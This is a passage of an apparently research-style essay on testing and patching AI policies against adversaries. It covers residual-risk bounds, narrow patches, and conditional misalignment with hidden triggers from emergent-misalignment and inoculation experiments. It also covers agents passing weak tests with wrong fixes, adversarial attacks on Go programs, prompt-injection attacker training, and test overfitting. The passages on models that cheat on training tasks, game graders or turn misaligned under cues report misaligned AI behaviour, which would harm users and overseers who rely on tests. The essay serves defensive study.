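For the policy with twenty modes, 10,000 random trials give a limit of 20/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.00074 failures per use. The expected risk equals this limit because every mode has the worst-case rate, 1/t. After 100,000 trials, the limit is ten times lower and the expected risk is far below it. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that for faults with rates spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit from evidence that the failure rates of real faults follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

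The third step depends on the same λ measuring both how quickly testers find a fault and how much harm it does. When an attacker chooses the inputs, one number no longer measures both. A mode's contribution after k rounds is p(1 − q)ᵏ. If q is zero, the contribution stays at p however long the testing goes on, so the limit no longer falls with time.

Developers could recover a weaker guarantee if they knew that, for every mode, a round of searching is at least c times as likely to find it as one ordinary use is to trigger it. By the same argument, the remaining risk after k rounds would then be at most N/(eck). In the example c is 100, because the attacker finds even the hard modes with probability 0.01 per round, compared with 0.0001 for an ordinary use. But the test record contains no information about this ratio for modes the attacker has never found, which are the ones that matter here.

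Searching can still be a good way to reduce risk, even without the guarantee. In the example, ten rounds lower the risk as much as about 7,900 random trials would, so searching is more efficient if a round takes less effort than 790 trials. Frankl and colleagues add that when failures are extremely rare in use, searching is the only hope of further improvement, even though it cannot demonstrate that improvement.

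The N/(et) limit assumes that developers can estimate N, that they notice and correct every fault that causes a failure, and that the mix of inputs stays the same. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the limit on an experiment with three versions of a program that contained 31 known faults between them. Most of the times to the next failure were longer than the limit required, but one was far too short because of a fault that a correction had introduced. In software for telephone switches, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times longer than the limit required, but it fell again after long use, apparently when operators installed switches at new sites with different patterns of use. AI developers face a similar difficulty whenever a policy gets new users or new tools.

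### Patches that fix more or less than they should

Some real patches remove more than one mode. In the final of an automated software repair contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the system that *PatchIsland* (2026) describes wrote a single patch that fixed three vulnerabilities. Fixes for language models can also carry over to new cases. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer automated audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. A patch of this kind can remove hard modes along with the easy one that prompted it, so the sum overstates the remaining risk.

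Other patches add failures. Gemma-3-27B-IT often gives distressed-sounding replies when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained it to reply in that situation as calmly as it would to a fresh question, and the distressed-sounding replies almost disappeared. They then tested the patched model on a different problem. A model may take on a notorious person's character and views if a prompt lists facts about that person's life. When the list came after the question, the model's average alignment score across five such people fell from 77.8 before the patch to 48.0 after it, on a scale of 0 to 100.

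The same patch raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the list came before the question. A tester who tried only that order would have recorded a side benefit. Gautam and colleagues think that as the model learned to stay calm when a user pushes back, it also learned to cooperate when a user asks it to play a role.

In the twenty-mode example, the developers have made about eleven patches after ten rounds. If one patch in ten adds a new hard mode, the remaining risk is about 0.0010, compared with 0.0009 if none do. Such mistakes do less harm under random testing. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that a new fault is subject to the same limit as the old ones, counted from when it appeared, so its effect on the long-run prediction fades.

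A patch can also remove only part of a failure mode. Suppose each patch in the example stops the failure on the inputs the attacker tries but leaves half of the mode's risk on inputs the attacker never tries. The number of finds in each round and the chance of a clean test are the same as in the table, but after ten rounds the risk has fallen by about 27%, instead of the 55% with perfect patches.

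Narrow patches of this kind are common in software security, where researchers can compare a patch with a correct repair. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should pack a function call's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more. In one case it used the wrong threshold and left them unpacked, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled code crashed when it tried to read the missing list. The developers corrected the threshold. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls elsewhere could still cause one, and some inputs that had never caused a crash still produced wrong answers without warning.

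Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks. The best three stopped the reported crash in more than 97% of them. The success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw, and to about half when they also required the program to keep working on harmless inputs. They had chosen flaws whose cause is not where the program crashes, so the success rates are probably lower than for an average bug. But the results show how much a test can overstate a patch's success if it only repeats the original attack.

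A broader set of checks doesn't always solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of the DARPA contest, also tested two simpler repair agents. Manual reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches from one agent that passed every automatic check were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from the other. When a program ran forever, a common mistake was to cap the number of times a loop could repeat without fixing the cause. *PatchIsland* suggests that the quality of the checks matters a lot. Only 1 of its 33 patches for flaws that the organisers had planted was plausible but wrong, compared with 10 of 14 for unintended flaws, which had no well-designed tests of normal behaviour.

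Real attackers exploit the flaws that narrow patches leave. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, studied flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the software's makers learned of them. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of these were variants of flaws the makers had previously patched. Stone estimated that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the cases from that period.

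### Failures that return with a cue

A narrow patch to a language model can leave a *conditional failure*, which appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied how common training methods can produce such failures.

Dubiński and colleagues started from an effect known as emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security holes, it often begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. It may praise Nazis, lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice. The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. For each of three remedies that other researchers had proposed, Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question and had another language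 model judge them. They then repeated the test with cues from the training data added to the questions or to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

The first remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, and every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers gave three of the questions a maritime theme, such as by asking about boredom on a fishing trip, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

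In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. They then added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data. With this cue, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. One could therefore tell almost nothing from the standard questions alone about how much insecure code the models had seen, or how they would behave with the cue.

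The second remedy is to fine-tune the model on harmless examples after the bad ones. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue.

This is the only one of the three remedies that repairs a model after it has gone wrong, as a patch does. Developers apply the other two while the model is learning from the bad examples. This remedy also left by far the weakest conditional failure, so the 22.3% figure is better evidence of what happens when bad data gets into a large training mixture than of what patching does. But a rate of 0.41% is still about one misaligned answer in 240, and a tester who knew the cue and collected 100 answers would see no misaligned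 ones about two times in three.

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, makes the bad behaviour look acceptable during training. Developers add an instruction asking for the behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out once the model is in use. They want the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction and not with its normal role. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code by telling it during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. It later gave misaligned answers under some innocent instructions, such as one calling it a truth-seeking AI. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

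In another test, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question asked for a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as inoculation reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But restoring the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. With a different inoculating instruction, only wording very similar to that instruction brought it back. The triggers therefore depend on training details that an outside tester is unlikely to guess.

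Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples changes the model's general tendencies and also teaches it to behave badly in contexts that resemble the examples. The remedies remove most of the general change, but they may not remove all of the bad behavior in those contexts.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from a setting much closer to commercial training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) worked with models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The trigger was a whole type of task rather than a single word, and many users now give models tasks of this type every day.

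### How much a conditional failure matters

Dubiński and colleagues stress that the remedies still helped. They often eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts and also made it less frequent when the cue was present. In the sum, a mode's pᵢ is the share of uses that contain the trigger multiplied by the failure rate when the trigger is present. If one request in 100 contained the coding cue, a 22.3% failure rate with the cue would come to about 0.2% of all requests. But in a coding assistant, almost every request might contain the cue. The eight questions are also meant to provoke bad answers, so failure rates on everyday requests may be quite different.

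The strength of the effect varies between experiments. Dubiński and colleagues found a weaker effect when a model trained on its own answers or on answers that included written reasoning. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculating instruction brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers if the model had written the training answers itself, and in 21.6% if another model had. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of their experiments on Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 under a harmless cue, which agrees with the low rate in the original experiment on that model.

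Avoiding ordinary words in the inoculating instruction does not seem to prevent the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an instruction containing an invented word, which users would be unlikely to type by accident. Every cue tested raised the rate of misalignment. Instructions that negated the original or replaced the invented word with English synonyms often raised it too, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

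Developers who know what a model was trained on can make better guesses about its triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated small Qwen models against five kinds of bad advice. With no system prompt, the models with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average, but with the inoculating instruction restored the rate was 48.1%. (That instruction calls the model malicious and evil, so some of the increase may be simple obedience.)

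Kwon and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered, under many different instructions. The closer this activity was to the activity during inoculated training, the more misaligned answers the instruction tended to produce (rank correlation 0.89). Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor (0.67). In a second experiment, where the behaviour to suppress was writing in capital letters, the correlation was 0.90 for internal activity, while similarity in wording was slightly misleading (−0.24). An attacker with access to a model's internal activity could use the activity measure to decide which instructions to try first. But the finding is only a correlation, and the measure requires a record of the training context that caused the problem.

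Gautam and colleagues showed that developers can largely remove a conditional failure once they know its trigger. They inoculated three models against reckless advice on extreme sports, but the models still gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the inoculating instruction was restored. They then collected about 200 answers from each model without the instruction and trained the model to give the same answers with it. This brought the rate close to zero in all three models. The same amount of training on unrelated tasks had a much smaller effect.

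The repair also worked against reworded and indirect versions of the instruction, which produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. Results were similar for models trained on bad medical or financial advice, except that a general instruction to be malicious still produced noticeably more misaligned answers. The method starts from the inoculating instruction, which the researchers had written themselves. Developers who don't know that a conditional failure exists have no such instruction and have to rely on the attacker to find the trigger.

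## Fixed attackers and attackers retrained after each patch

The failures an attacker finds over many rounds depend largely on whether it changes when the policy does. A fixed attacker keeps the same method or list of inputs, so it is an easy way to check that a patch has removed a known failure. But if the loop stops when the policy passes a fixed attacker's test, it selects for policies that withstand that attacker and may withstand few other attacks. A learned attacker, such as Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor, also becomes fixed if nobody retrains it for the new policy.

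### Training against a one-step attack

Image classifiers provided an early and extreme example. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. In a common version of the problem, the attacker may change each colour value by up to ε = 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The quickest attack, called the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It works out how the classifier's loss (its error on the correct label) varies with each colour value, then moves every value by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss:

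change = ε · sign(gradient of the loss at the original image)

This is the best possible attack if the loss rises in a straight line from the original image to the edge of the permitted range. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it needs many times as much computation.

In adversarial training, developers attack the training images and train the classifier to label the altered images correctly. Training with the one-step attack takes little compute, but it had a reputation for failing. Wong, Rice and Kolter studied why in *Fast is better than free* (2020), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one version of their training, the one-step attack started from a random point in the permitted range and moved by 10 levels. The resulting classifier still labelled 46% of images correctly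 under a 50-step attack. When they lengthened the training attack's step to 16 levels, the figure was 0%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84% to 86%, so the classifier with no resistance would have scored higher on an ordinary test. Wong and colleagues called this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. It happens suddenly, often within one pass through the training data.

The one-step attack uses the gradient only at its starting point, so training can lower the penalty either by making the classifier correct throughout the permitted range or by bending the loss surface so that the attack's step no longer finds an input that fools the classifier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found evidence of bending. When the collapse occurs, the gradients at nearby points no longer align, and a single step stops leading towards the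 worst point. Kim, Lee and Lee found that a collapsed classifier could withstand the full step and still fail at a shorter step in the same direction. The attacker recomputed its step for every image and every version of the classifier, but training could still exploit its fixed method.

Starting from a random point was only a partial remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the collapse return when they allowed larger changes to the image, and they could produce it in a network with a single convolutional layer. In their experiments, penalising disagreement between nearby gradients prevented it. Wong and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. They ran the many-step attack on a few images during training and stopped when accuracy under that attack fell. Both groups already had a stronger attack to compare with, whereas developers whose strongest attack was the one-step method would have seen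 the classifier pass.

### Code fixes that pass a fixed set of tests

A list of tests can also be a fixed attacker. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and an AI agent's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that accompanied the human developers' fix. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may accept wrong fixes or reject right ones when an agent changes the code differently.

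Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used language models to strengthen the tests. They first added tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. Then they generated plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and wrote further tests to reject them. In one problem from the web framework Django, the correct fix converts a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion had passed.

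Of the 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened ones. The fixes came from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. Some of the rejected fixes may be valid, because language models judged which alternatives were equivalent to the human fix. However, Yu and colleagues also loosened tests that seemed to accept only one solution.

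They found about as many problems with weak tests in SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 45.9% of the tasks. A gate that most candidates fail can therefore still be bad at rejecting wrong answers. The tasks may be hard, and just as many of the candidates that pass may satisfy the tests without solving the problem.

### Attacking each new patch

A developer can instead have the attacker search the patched version for a new attack. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) did this with 101 known security flaws in real programs. One AI agent produces a working exploit, and a second agent patches the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then looks for a different exploit of the same flaw in the patched program. Every later patch must block all the exploits found so far. The process stops when the first agent finds no new exploit, or after four rounds.

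In 41 of the 99 runs that reached the stage of attacking a patch, the attacker found a way around a patch that had already passed its gate. Without the second attack, developers would have accepted all 41 patches. The researchers ran the programs to confirm that each exploit worked, but they did not check automatically that it was different in kind, so they treat 41% as an upper limit. With three other language models, the rates were between 31% and 47%.

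The rate did not fall in later rounds, although the later groups are small. The last column of the table is an added calculation of what would happen if every attack had the same 42% chance of success, the average over all rounds.

| Round | Patches attacked | Bypasses found | Expected with a constant 42% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

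The constant rate fits well, so the sequence of finds is about what one would expect if no patch had made the next attack any harder. All but four of the 99 runs still ended with a round in which the attacker found nothing, because an attacker that fails 58% of the time soon has such a round. A loop can therefore end without having made progress.

The same figures also fit a more hopeful explanation. Only patches that the attacker has already beaten once reach the second round, and these may address flaws that are unusually hard to repair. Each patch could then be a real improvement even if the rate stayed level, because the easy cases drop out.

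Telling these apart requires attacks that played no part in the repair. Iranmanesh and colleagues had written such attacks by hand and kept them from the agents. Among the handwritten attacks that the program's official fix blocks, the share blocked by the patches rose from 80.9% before the repeated attacks to 84.7% after them. Among those that get past the official fix, it rose from 47.1% to 62.5%. The repeated attacks did not lower the score on any flaw, and most of the gain on the second kind came in the first two rounds. So hardening helped more than one would expect from the record of finds.

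Of the 98 patches that the process finally accepted, 22 still let through at least one hidden attack that the official fix blocks. In one case the attacker found no bypass, yet the patch blocked fewer of the hidden attacks than a patch made in one pass without an exploit to work from. The first exploit had led the patching agent to focus on one route to the flaw, and the attacker then missed the others.

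The number of successful attacks found is a poor guide to the quality of the result. GLM 5.2, the model whose attacks succeeded most often, also produced the patches that blocked the most hidden attacks. The same model attacked and repaired in each run, so both results could reflect its general ability. But a high count may also mean the search was thorough, and a developer who treats it as a bad sign would prefer a weaker attacker.

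### When the attacker almost always wins

Two other experiments from 2026 report much higher rates, but both need careful reading. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing five programs whose flaws were not public. The attacker could read each repair, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the source code before the attacker replied.

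However, the attacker also won if the repair failed to build or broke the program's normal functions. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, and they say the wins can't all be counted as bypasses. In a separate test on the same five programs, repairs by seven AI systems scored an average of zero on two of the programs and 0.08 out of 1 on a third. Many of the 115 wins may therefore reflect repairs that never worked. The same work gives a cleaner figure, limited to cases where the original exploit had stopped working and the program had not changed between tests. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of those 524 cases, or 18%. Some of the cases involved unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so the figure isn't a failure rate for finished patches.

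In the second experiment, reported in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical tasks and graded their answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. A model wrote the rubrics, and answers could often score well by touching on each topic without being useful. Before each task was used for training, an adversary wrote the most useless answer it could that still scored highly, while another copy of the model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the useless answer did too well, the system repaired the rubric and attacked it again, up to two times.

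After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). Yet the average lead of the useless answer over the honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01 among the rewrites that the system kept. Both results are possible because the adversary won unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher, so an exploit that had gone from a large lead to a tie still counted as a win. The fall is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the system kept a rewrite only if a fresh attack on it had a smaller lead than before. But the model trained on the repaired rubrics also did better on a separate set of tasks written by physicians, scoring 0.533 compared with 0.506 for a similar system without the adversary.

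This kind of partial repair can help a grader because training follows differences in score, so a useless answer that only ties is reinforced less than one that wins. It doesn't help a strict test gate. If one failure is bad enough to rule a policy out, making that failure less rewarding for the attacker doesn't change the verdict.

### Go programs after several rounds of retraining

KataGo is the best-documented case of the loop applied to a policy in the strict sense, rather than to a program's source code or a rubric. It plays the board game Go far better than any human, combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

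In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against a KataGo network using 4,096 visits, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Its method, the cyclic attack, exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the training games, starting in December 2022. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied what happened as attackers and defenders took turns.

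| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the new training | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attacker with a different method | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

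The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, so a gate that used only that attacker would have passed it. The May 2024 network had also trained on positions from both attackers that beat the December network, and it still lost more than half its games to another variant of the cyclic attack, even with a very large search budget. Win rates at different numbers of visits aren't directly comparable, because more search usually helps the defender.

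Tseng and colleagues then ran the loop for nine rounds, with a much larger share of attack games than KataGo's developer had used. In each round, they trained the network until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new network. Each network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. But the attacker trained after the last round beat the final network in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, even though training the attacker had taken only 26% as much computing power as training the network.

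They also trained a separate attacker that had not played any of the earlier networks, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final network. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection when the network could search deeply, but almost none when it searched less. At 256 visits, the new attacker began winning most of its games earlier in its training than the original attacker had when playing the unprotected network.

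In a third experiment, the researchers built a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Because the weakness also appeared in a different type of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, which trained all these programs. A program that only plays copies of itself may never reach the positions that would correct a mistake both sides make.

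More recent evidence is anecdotal. In a livestream reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said people can now beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately foolish, chaotic moves. He gave no program version or match record. His remark is plausible because human experts had already reproduced several of the attacks by hand in the earlier experiments, but it can't show whether the newest networks are weaker or stronger than those of 2024.

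### Old fixes that come undone

A loop with a retrained attacker can also return to the same weaknesses indefinitely, which is called *cycling*. Suppose a policy has three weaknesses, A, B and C, and its training keeps only the two most recent fixes. The attacker finds A, then B, then C, and the developers fix each in turn, but fixing C removes the fix for A. The attacker then finds A again, and the sequence repeats. In every round the developers can truthfully report that the policy withstands the latest attack. The usual cause of cycling is *forgetting*, in which training on new examples undoes what a network learned from old ones.

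The remedy for forgetting is to keep testing against the old attackers or keep their examples in the training data. Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every network. With at least 16 visits, each network typically beat all the attackers that came before it, so there was little sign of forgetting. They attribute this to the training data, which still contained games from every earlier round. P2Patch gets a similar result by rejecting any final patch that reopens an earlier exploit.

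Other systems have done worse. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes wind farm controllers trained in alternation with adversaries that feed them false sensor readings. Each new adversary consistently beat its controller, and few of the controllers did well against a broad range of adversaries. Forgetting would produce this pattern, but so would never having learned a good defence. A controller that beat an adversary in one round and lost to the same adversary later would be evidence of forgetting.

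New weaknesses can also appear without any forgetting. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a small example with a neural network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. A learned attacker fooled the network in 91.2% of attempts before the researchers retrained the network on those attacks, and in 16.2% afterward. Successes at the main weak point fell by 96%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the repaired network, then found a different main weak point. The fix held, but the old attacker's 16.2% success rate measured only how well it held, not how easily the repaired network could be fooled.

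### Attackers that settle on a few attacks

Retraining the attacker helps only if it explores different kinds of attack. All nine attackers in the Go loop used some form of the cyclic attack. Each started from the previous attacker, which could already win that way, so variations on the cyclic attack were the easiest thing to learn. The different method in the table came from an attacker that started from an early stage of training, before it had come to rely on the cyclic attack. Starting early doesn't guarantee a different method, since the separate attacker trained against the final network also started there and returned to the cyclic attack.

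Attackers can also stop improving, which makes a network look more robust than it is. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the Go loop, the new attacker did rather badly against the network it was supposed to beat. But the ninth attacker later beat all three networks, even when they searched deeply, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that these networks had been no more robust than the rest. A gate at one of those rounds would have let a network through because the attacker's training had gone badly.

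The attacker's training settings also matter. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 2,328 learned attackers, with many different training settings, against each of several defended policies. Earlier work had used 30, 50 or 216. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one policy had little overlap with those that worked best against another. An attacker retrained with last round's settings may therefore be weaker against the new policy.

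Working with language models, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) tried to prevent this narrowing by training an attacker against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model, placed in text it reads while working, such as a web page. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders for resisting and finishing their task. Training both sides together made the defenders more robust to attacks outside the training set. Wallace and colleagues say the variety of defenders also keeps the attacker from overfitting to a single model.

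### When the loop converges

The loop must eventually end if a policy has a finite number of failure modes and each patch permanently removes at least one without adding another, because the attacker runs out of failures to find. But P2Patch's record shows that a loop can also end because the attacker performed poorly in one round. The ending would show that no failures remain only if the attacker always found a failure when one existed, and no attacker described here comes close to that.

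There can also be far more failure modes than a person would count. To a human player, all the cyclic attacks on KataGo are one weakness, and a beginner can learn to avoid it from a short explanation. The networks seem to learn each variation almost separately, and a fix for one shape of ring carries over poorly to the next. In the residual-risk model, the cyclic attacks therefore behave like a great many failure modes. Finding each new variation also took a lot of computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

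Game theory explains more exactly when taking turns works. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the players take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last choice, they cycle forever. If each instead chooses the best reply to the full history of the other's choices, a procedure called fictitious play, their average behaviour settles down. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this holds for any two-player game with finitely many options and strictly opposed interests. Keeping all the old attacks in the training data brings the loop closer to fictitious play.

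However, the theorem guarantees less than a developer needs. It applies to the average over all the versions, but developers run only the last one. It also requires each side to find a true best reply in every round, which the stuck Go attackers failed to do. Even after the game settles, the attacker may still succeed some of the time. The loop would then have found the best available policy, but that policy could be too dangerous to run.

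Tseng and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful about defending Go programs. Any fixed attack took few resources to defend against, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all possible ones. They suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attackers, and for training methods that maintain a population of opponents.

### From software and graders to AI policies

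In the software experiments, researchers can run an exploit to see whether it works, and they can compare a patch with the official fix. Tests of AI policies often lack these checks. Another model usually has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful, and nobody has a correct version of the policy for comparison.

Retraining can also change a policy's behaviour anywhere, whereas a software patch changes only a few lines of a program. The Gemma model, for example, became calmer under criticism but easier to draw into playing notorious people. The software results are therefore probably too favourable on this point. In policies, old fixes are likely to stop working more often and patches are likely to create more new failures, unless the developers keep testing for both.

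P2Patch's attackers looked for new ways to exploit a software flaw that someone had already reported. The 41% therefore measures how often the repair of one flaw was incomplete, not how many other flaws a program contains. An attacker looking for any serious failure in a policy can search much more widely, which could make its task easier or harder.

The Go results come from real policies, but those policies lost to an opponent that deliberately trained against a frozen copy and chose half the moves. An ordinary opponent would hardly ever produce the positions that led to these losses. This is the relevant kind of test for a policy that hostile users will attack. If developers mainly fear accidents, the results show them that failures survive many rounds of patching, but not how often they would occur in normal use.

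*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that its researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to withstand an opponent, and search should catch many of the network's mistakes. The article warns that results in Go may not generalise. A language model faces far more kinds of input, but unlike KataGo, it can also learn from a written explanation of a weakness.

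The closest evidence on commercial language models comes from OpenAI's sequence of attackers. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has trained every main model since GPT-5.2 against progressively stronger attackers. The strongest, GPT-Red, found working attacks on every earlier model in the series up to GPT-5.5, including those trained against earlier attackers. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, and the new model was highly robust across a broad set of tests. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as far from solved and plan to keep training stronger attackers.

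## How repeated use wears out a test

A bad policy can pass a test even if it behaves the same in testing as in use. If developers test it often enough, it will eventually pass by luck. And if they use each result to decide what to change next, their changes will start to fit the particular test and not just the problem it stands for.

### Passing by luck

Suppose a gate runs 200 fresh random trials and lets a policy run if it fails at most two of them. The developers want a failure rate of no more than 1%, but the policy's true rate is 2%. (Gates for dangerous failures need far lower rates, but the arithmetic works the same way.) The chance of passing is the chance of zero, one or two failures:

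0.98²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ + 19,900 × 0.02² × 0.98¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.018 + 0.072 + 0.146 ≈ 0.24

So the gate stops this policy about 76% of the time. If the developers resubmit it unchanged after every failure, it has about a 93% chance of passing within ten attempts.

| True failure rate | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 24% | 93% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 46% |
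| 4% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Repetition mostly helps policies close to the limit. A policy that fails 5% of the time will probably still not have passed after ten attempts. But near the limit, repeated attempts remove almost all of the gate's ability to distinguish between policies. On a single attempt, a policy with the intended 1% failure rate is 2.9 times as likely to pass as one with a 2% rate. With ten attempts, it is only 1.07 times as likely to pass at least once.

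Developers can do this without meaning to, because a patch that doesn't change the failure rate amounts to a resubmission, and they may not know that the patch had no effect. The full test record would usually reveal that the policy fails too often. A policy that first passes on its tenth attempt has typically failed about 44 of its 2,000 trials, whereas a 1% failure rate would give about 20, but someone who sees only the last test sees at most two failures.

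### Learning from each result

This kind of luck requires fresh trials or some randomness in the policy's behaviour. If the test is a fixed list of inputs and the policy always responds in the same way, resubmitting it unchanged gives the same result. But a fixed list has another weakness, because developers learn about it from every result.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts two ways of testing many models on the same data. In the first, an experimenter designs all the models before testing any of them. The best score will be a little too high, but the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so a test set of 10,000 examples is enough to test a great many. In the second, called adaptive data analysis, the experimenter sees how each model did before designing the next, and the error can grow much faster. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing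 overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), k well-chosen questions about a test set of n examples can produce an error proportional to √(k/n).

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose right answers were decided by coin flips, so nobody can really do better than 50%. A developer submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, and the luckiest set scores about 51.6%. The developer then uses the scores for the first time, reversing the answers in every set that scored below half and submitting the majority vote of all 1,000 sets. This last submission scores about 60% on the test, although it would still score 50% on new questions.

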